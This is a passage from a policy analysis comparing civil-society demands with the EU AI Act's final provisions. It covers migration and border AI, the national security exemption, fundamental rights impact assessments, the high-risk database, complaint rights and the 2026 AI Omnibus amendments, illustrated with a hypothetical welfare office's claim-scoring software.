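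The second category shows how far the Act falls short of the coalition's demand. An authority may use AI to rank visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, with nationality as one indicator. The Commission treats this as high-risk, and as prohibited only if it amounts to social scoring. The coalition wanted to ban such profiling outright.

Forecasting falls outside the high-risk list when it concerns groups rather than identifiable people. Software that predicts how many people will arrive on a route next month is not high-risk, although Parliament had tried to include it. If an authority uses the same statistics to decide whether to check a named traveller, the combined system becomes high-risk. The Commission also leaves out systems that check whether a passport is genuine, estimate the length of a queue, or flag unusual vehicles without assessing the people inside.

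The argument for excluding forecasts is that they involve no decision about any individual, and Vavoula accepts that they can help authorities prepare enough reception places. But a government can use the same forecast to send patrols or to pay a neighbouring country to stop people before they reach the border. The coalition therefore demanded a ban only on forecasts used to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration". That ban would have been difficult to enforce because governments can use the same software for either purpose. Parliament's proposal to list the software as high-risk would have been easier to enforce.

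Two of the coalition's broader claims about migration go too far. It complained that the high-risk list omits fingerprint scanners and other non-remote identification systems. But the entry on identifying people, as quoted in a presentation by eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's migration databases, is not limited to remote systems and exempts only the verification of travel documents. A scanner that uses AI to identify an asylum seeker therefore seems to be covered. The coalition also claimed that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration. But the ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data applies to border authorities, and the Commission has confirmed that the Act covers Frontex, the EU's border agency.

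Vavoula warns that authorities could use the exceptions for live identification against migrants, since many countries treat breaches of immigration law as crimes. The exception for suspects offers less room for this than she suggests, because irregular entry is not among the offences in Annex II. Her point about trafficking is stronger. People arriving by boat may well be victims, and authorities could use a search for them as a pretext for scanning everyone, although the Act requires police to look for specific victims.

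The EU's own databases have the longest grace period. They include Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers and people who cross borders irregularly, the Visa Information System and the Schengen Information System. Under Article 111, AI components of these databases that are in service before 2 August 2027 need not comply with the Act until 31 December 2030. The EU is linking the databases so that authorities can search them together, and it expected to finish in 2027. It delayed the high-risk rules because applying them earlier would have meant changing systems still under construction. Vavoula finds the delay understandable, but warns that it could leave one component, a repository that produces anonymised statistics, without supervision under either data protection law or the AI Act until 2030.

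The coalition feared that the surveillance would have become normal by then. But the extension does not cover Article 5, so the bans already apply to these databases.

### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. HRW and its partners had asked the negotiators to reject this exemption, which came from the Council. In April 2024 the coalition described the result as a "largely digital rights-free zone" in which governments could introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. It wanted governments to justify exceptions case by case.

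The Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act does not apply when an intelligence agency uses live facial recognition to gather intelligence, or hires a company to do so. But the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for such purposes. A company that sells the same system to police and to intelligence agencies must comply with the Act, and police who use it to prevent a terrorist attack are engaged in law enforcement, so Article 5 binds them. The Commission also cites Court of Justice rulings that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

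The European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions still bind intelligence agencies, so "rights-free" is an exaggeration. The coalition's stronger, more specific objection was that it saw no clear national procedures for checking whether a claimed threat is real and serious enough to justify the system. One agency could need a judge's authorisation under the Act to use cameras at a station while another used identical cameras there without it, and passengers could not tell which agency was watching them.

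## Impact assessments, public registers and remedies: the demands and the law

Many of the systems that the coalition failed to get banned are high-risk under the Act, so people's protection depends on what deployers must do before and after using them. In the July 2023 statement that Human Rights Watch signed, the groups wanted every deployer, public or private, to conduct and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before each deployment of a high-risk system, and to "meaningfully engage civil society and affected people" in the process.

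Article 27 of the adopted Act requires a FRIA, but it applies to fewer deployers than the coalition wanted and asks less of them.

### Who must carry out an assessment

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act, gives the original wording. The duty falls on three kinds of deployer:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
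- anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

The Act's explanation of "public services", reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, so a private hospital or housing association would probably have to assess a high-risk system.

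Most other private deployers do not have to carry out a FRIA. An employer who buys software to rank job applicants does not need one, although recruitment software is on the high-risk list. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes, AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, is also exempt. So is AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

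One argument for the narrower scope is that people cannot switch to another public authority when one treats them badly, whereas a jobseeker can apply to another firm. But if most large employers buy the same ranking software, applying elsewhere will often mean being ranked by the same software again.

A deployer must complete the FRIA before first using the system and update the information if anything relevant changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using a template that the Commission's AI Office has to supply.

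### A welfare office scores its claimants

A city welfare office that handles 40,000 benefit claims a year might buy software that scores each claim for the likelihood of an error. Staff would investigate the 2,000 claims with the highest scores before paying them. The office would need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

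Based on a trial, the office expects to find errors in 500 of the 2,000 claims. The other 1,500 claimants are entitled to their money but will wait six weeks longer for it.

| What Article 27 requires | What the office might write |
| --- | --- |
| How the deployer will use the system | The software scores every new claim. Staff investigate the 2,000 highest-scoring claims before paying. |
| How long and how often | Daily, for two years |
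| Who is likely to be affected | All claimants, especially single parents with irregular wages |
| Specific risks of harm | About 1,500 people a year wait six weeks for money they are owed. Some fall behind on rent. |
| Human oversight | A trained officer reads each flagged claim and can overrule the score. |
| Measures if the harm occurs | Emergency payments, a complaints desk, and a manager who can suspend the software |

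The office sends this to the regulator and can start using the software, because Article 27 does not require anyone's approval.

Under the coalition's version, the office would also have had to involve claimants and the groups that represent them. Single parents might have pointed out that the software mistakes irregular shift pay for undeclared income, and the office could have corrected the error before any payment was late. The office would have had to publish the whole assessment, not just the summary the Act requires. It would also have needed a new FRIA to extend the software to disability benefits later, whereas Article 27 might let it reuse the old one.

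### Objections to Article 27

In their April 2024 assessment, Amnesty International and its coalition partners doubted that FRIAs would prevent violations. They objected that deployers, though required to list the risks, have no explicit duty to judge whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible.

This is an accurate reading of Article 27. The welfare office can record 1,500 late payments and go ahead without asking whether finding 500 errors justifies the delays. The coalition also says that deployers need only plan for harm that has already happened. This is less fair, because the FRIA must also describe human oversight, which can stop some mistakes before they cause harm.

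Other provisions fill part of the gap. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable, although a software company may know little about this city's claimants. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, goes further than Article 27. It would almost certainly require the welfare office to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The office would have to examine whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require, and how it will address the risks. If the risk would remain high, the office must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

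How well this works depends on the quality of the DPIA. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty and seven other groups, accepts that a good DPIA covers all fundamental rights. But it argues that most organisations focus on data security, and that some harm comes from automation itself or from data that isn't personal. An office whose DPIA covered only data security could easily overlook the unpaid rent.

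The coalition also objected that consultation was not mandatory, because negotiators had removed the requirement late in the talks. A recital to the Act suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, and the GDPR requires organisations to seek people's views "where appropriate", but a claimants' association can't insist on being heard under either. A small town would have to spend time and money on compulsory consultation, which might turn into a formality, but the people who receive the late payments are the most likely to know why the software gets their claims wrong.

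The remaining objection was to secrecy for police and migration authorities. Part of this was the coalition's fear that authorities would cite public security to misuse an exemption from notifying the regulator. That exemption applies only when a regulator has authorised the temporary use of a system that has not yet passed the normal checks, so the regulator already knows about the system. The coalition's concern about the public database is better founded.

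### The public database and its closed section

The Act sets up an EU database where providers register their high-risk systems and describe each system's purpose, the information it uses and how it works. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 131*, the public should be able to search the database by keyword.

Under the Commission's proposal, only providers would have had to register high-risk AI systems. The coalition demanded that all deployers of high-risk systems register too, and that deployers in the public sphere register every AI system, whatever its risk. It says it persuaded legislators to include deployers, but the Act covers only those that are public authorities or act on their behalf. The welfare office must register its use of the software and add summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. A private employer doesn't have to register its use,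 so a jobseeker can find out that a recruitment product exists but not which companies use it.

Article 49(4) moves registration for policing, migration, asylum and border control to a "secure non-public section", as activeMind.legal's *Article 49* shows. SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration* adds that only the Commission and certain national authorities have access, and that providers can leave out some information there, including the description of the data the system uses and its operating logic.

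Some secrecy is reasonable, since a smuggler who knew what triggers a border check could avoid it. But this doesn't explain why the public can't even be told that a police force uses a particular kind of software.

The coalition went slightly too far when it claimed that the public would not even learn that an authority uses a high-risk system. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists a separate duty to inform people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them. But police can delay or withhold this information in some circumstances, and a notice to one visa applicant does not help a journalist find out how many authorities use the same tool.

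### Complaints and explanations

The coalition asked for a right to complain to a national authority, a right to be represented, standalone complaints by public interest organisations, and effective remedies. In April 2024 it reported that the Act provided for neither representation nor complaints by public interest organisations.

The claim about organisations seems wrong. Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority. A registered association is a legal person, so Amnesty or EDRi could complain without first finding a victim.

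The complaint may not achieve much, however. The authority has to take it into account in its market surveillance, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The GDPR is stronger, because someone whose complaint a data protection authority ignores can go to court and can ask a non-profit organisation to act for them. The AI Act has no general equivalent. Legislators added the Act to the EU directive on collective actions, which lets approved consumer organisations sue traders, but this would not help a benefit claimant in a dispute with a public office.

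Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI output. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that EU or national law can restrict this right.

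If the welfare office refuses a claim, for example, it might have to explain that a high score led to the investigation and that the officer then found undeclared income. It is less clear what the 1,500 people whose payments were late could demand, because the office may argue that a delay is not a decision. The right also covers private deployers that don't have to carry out an FRIA, so a rejected job applicant could use it against an employer.

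### When a provider declares its system not high-risk

All these duties depend on whether a system counts as high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, a provider can conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The coalition, which had opposed this option during the trilogues, warned that it would encourage large companies to under-classify their systems.

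The exception has limits that the coalition left out when it later called it "a self-regulatory exercise". Providers can never use it for systems that profile people, which rules out the welfare software, though a program that only forwards letters to the right department would probably qualify. Providers must also document their reasoning, and regulators can examine it and overrule them. This is more supervision than companies faced under the voluntary principles that Bacciarelli criticised. But the provider makes the first decision, and a mistake can leave people without a FRIA or a right to an explanation until a regulator notices.

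Regulators and outsiders can look for such mistakes in the database, because Article 49(2) requires providers to register the systems they have exempted. This duty also covers systems for police and migration authorities, although the coalition claimed that it does not. Article 49(4) puts those entries in the non-public section too, so regulators can see them but the public cannot.

### The AI Omnibus

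On 19 November 2025, before most of these rules had begun to apply, the Commission proposed to change them. It argued mainly that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise the Act. It therefore wanted the high-risk rules to start only once standards or other compliance tools were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed to abolish the requirement to register exempted systems.

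Niestadt reports that the Commission expected its changes to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including €68 million to €204 million from the delay. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Telecoms companies supported dropping the registration duty, but the EU's data protection authorities and civil society groups opposed it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, broadly supported the proposal but did not want a provider's decision exempting its own system to remain purely internal.

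The deal of 7 May 2026 replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the deal entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started. For the systems listed in Annex III, which include the welfare software, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

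The European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty in Article 49(2) but shortened the entry. Providers must still name the exemption condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why their system qualifies or list the countries where they sell it. A journalist might therefore read that a product performs a "narrow procedural task" but not why the provider thinks so, though regulators can request the full reasoning.

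FRIAs also remain. Where a DPIA already meets a requirement of Article 27, the deployer may now copy the relevant parts into the FRIA or refer to them. EDRi and its partners accept that this could avoid duplication, but fear that deployers will point to the DPIA and skip the rest of the FRIA. That would breach Article 27, but the regulator would have to read both documents to detect it.

The amended Article 77 also requires equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. EDRi and its partners expect this to slow oversight of police and migration systems in particular. The rights bodies can still ask deployers for documents directly where other laws allow it.

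In June 2026 Amnesty International joined EDRi in urging Parliament and the member states to reject the deal. The groups mainly objected that the EU had reopened hard-won safeguards before testing them. They argued that guidance and better-resourced authorities would have solved the practical problems. HRW was not among the nine organisations behind the joint position, so the position is evidence of Amnesty's view but not of HRW's or Bacciarelli's.

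They also warned that the delay rewards companies for selling systems early, and the transitional rules confirm this. If the welfare office starts using its software in October 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. If it waits until January 2028 and buys a newly launched product, it needs a FRIA before first use. A private bank with an older credit-scoring system has no final deadline while the design stays the same. Copies sold after December 2027 can also benefit from these rules if the provider put the same model on the market before that date.

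The postponement does not formally cover registration or the right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49* and *Article 86* place both outside the delayed sections, so they have technically applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in a delayed section, and it is doubtful that anyone can enforce either provision before December 2027. People can already complain about prohibited practices.

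The Commission's argument for delay is stronger for providers than for deployers. A software company may need a technical standard to know how accurate or secure its product must be. The welfare office can record who will be paid late without one, although it needs information about the product's risks from the provider, whose duties start at the same time.

Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time. The standards bodies have been slow to use that time. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in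 development.
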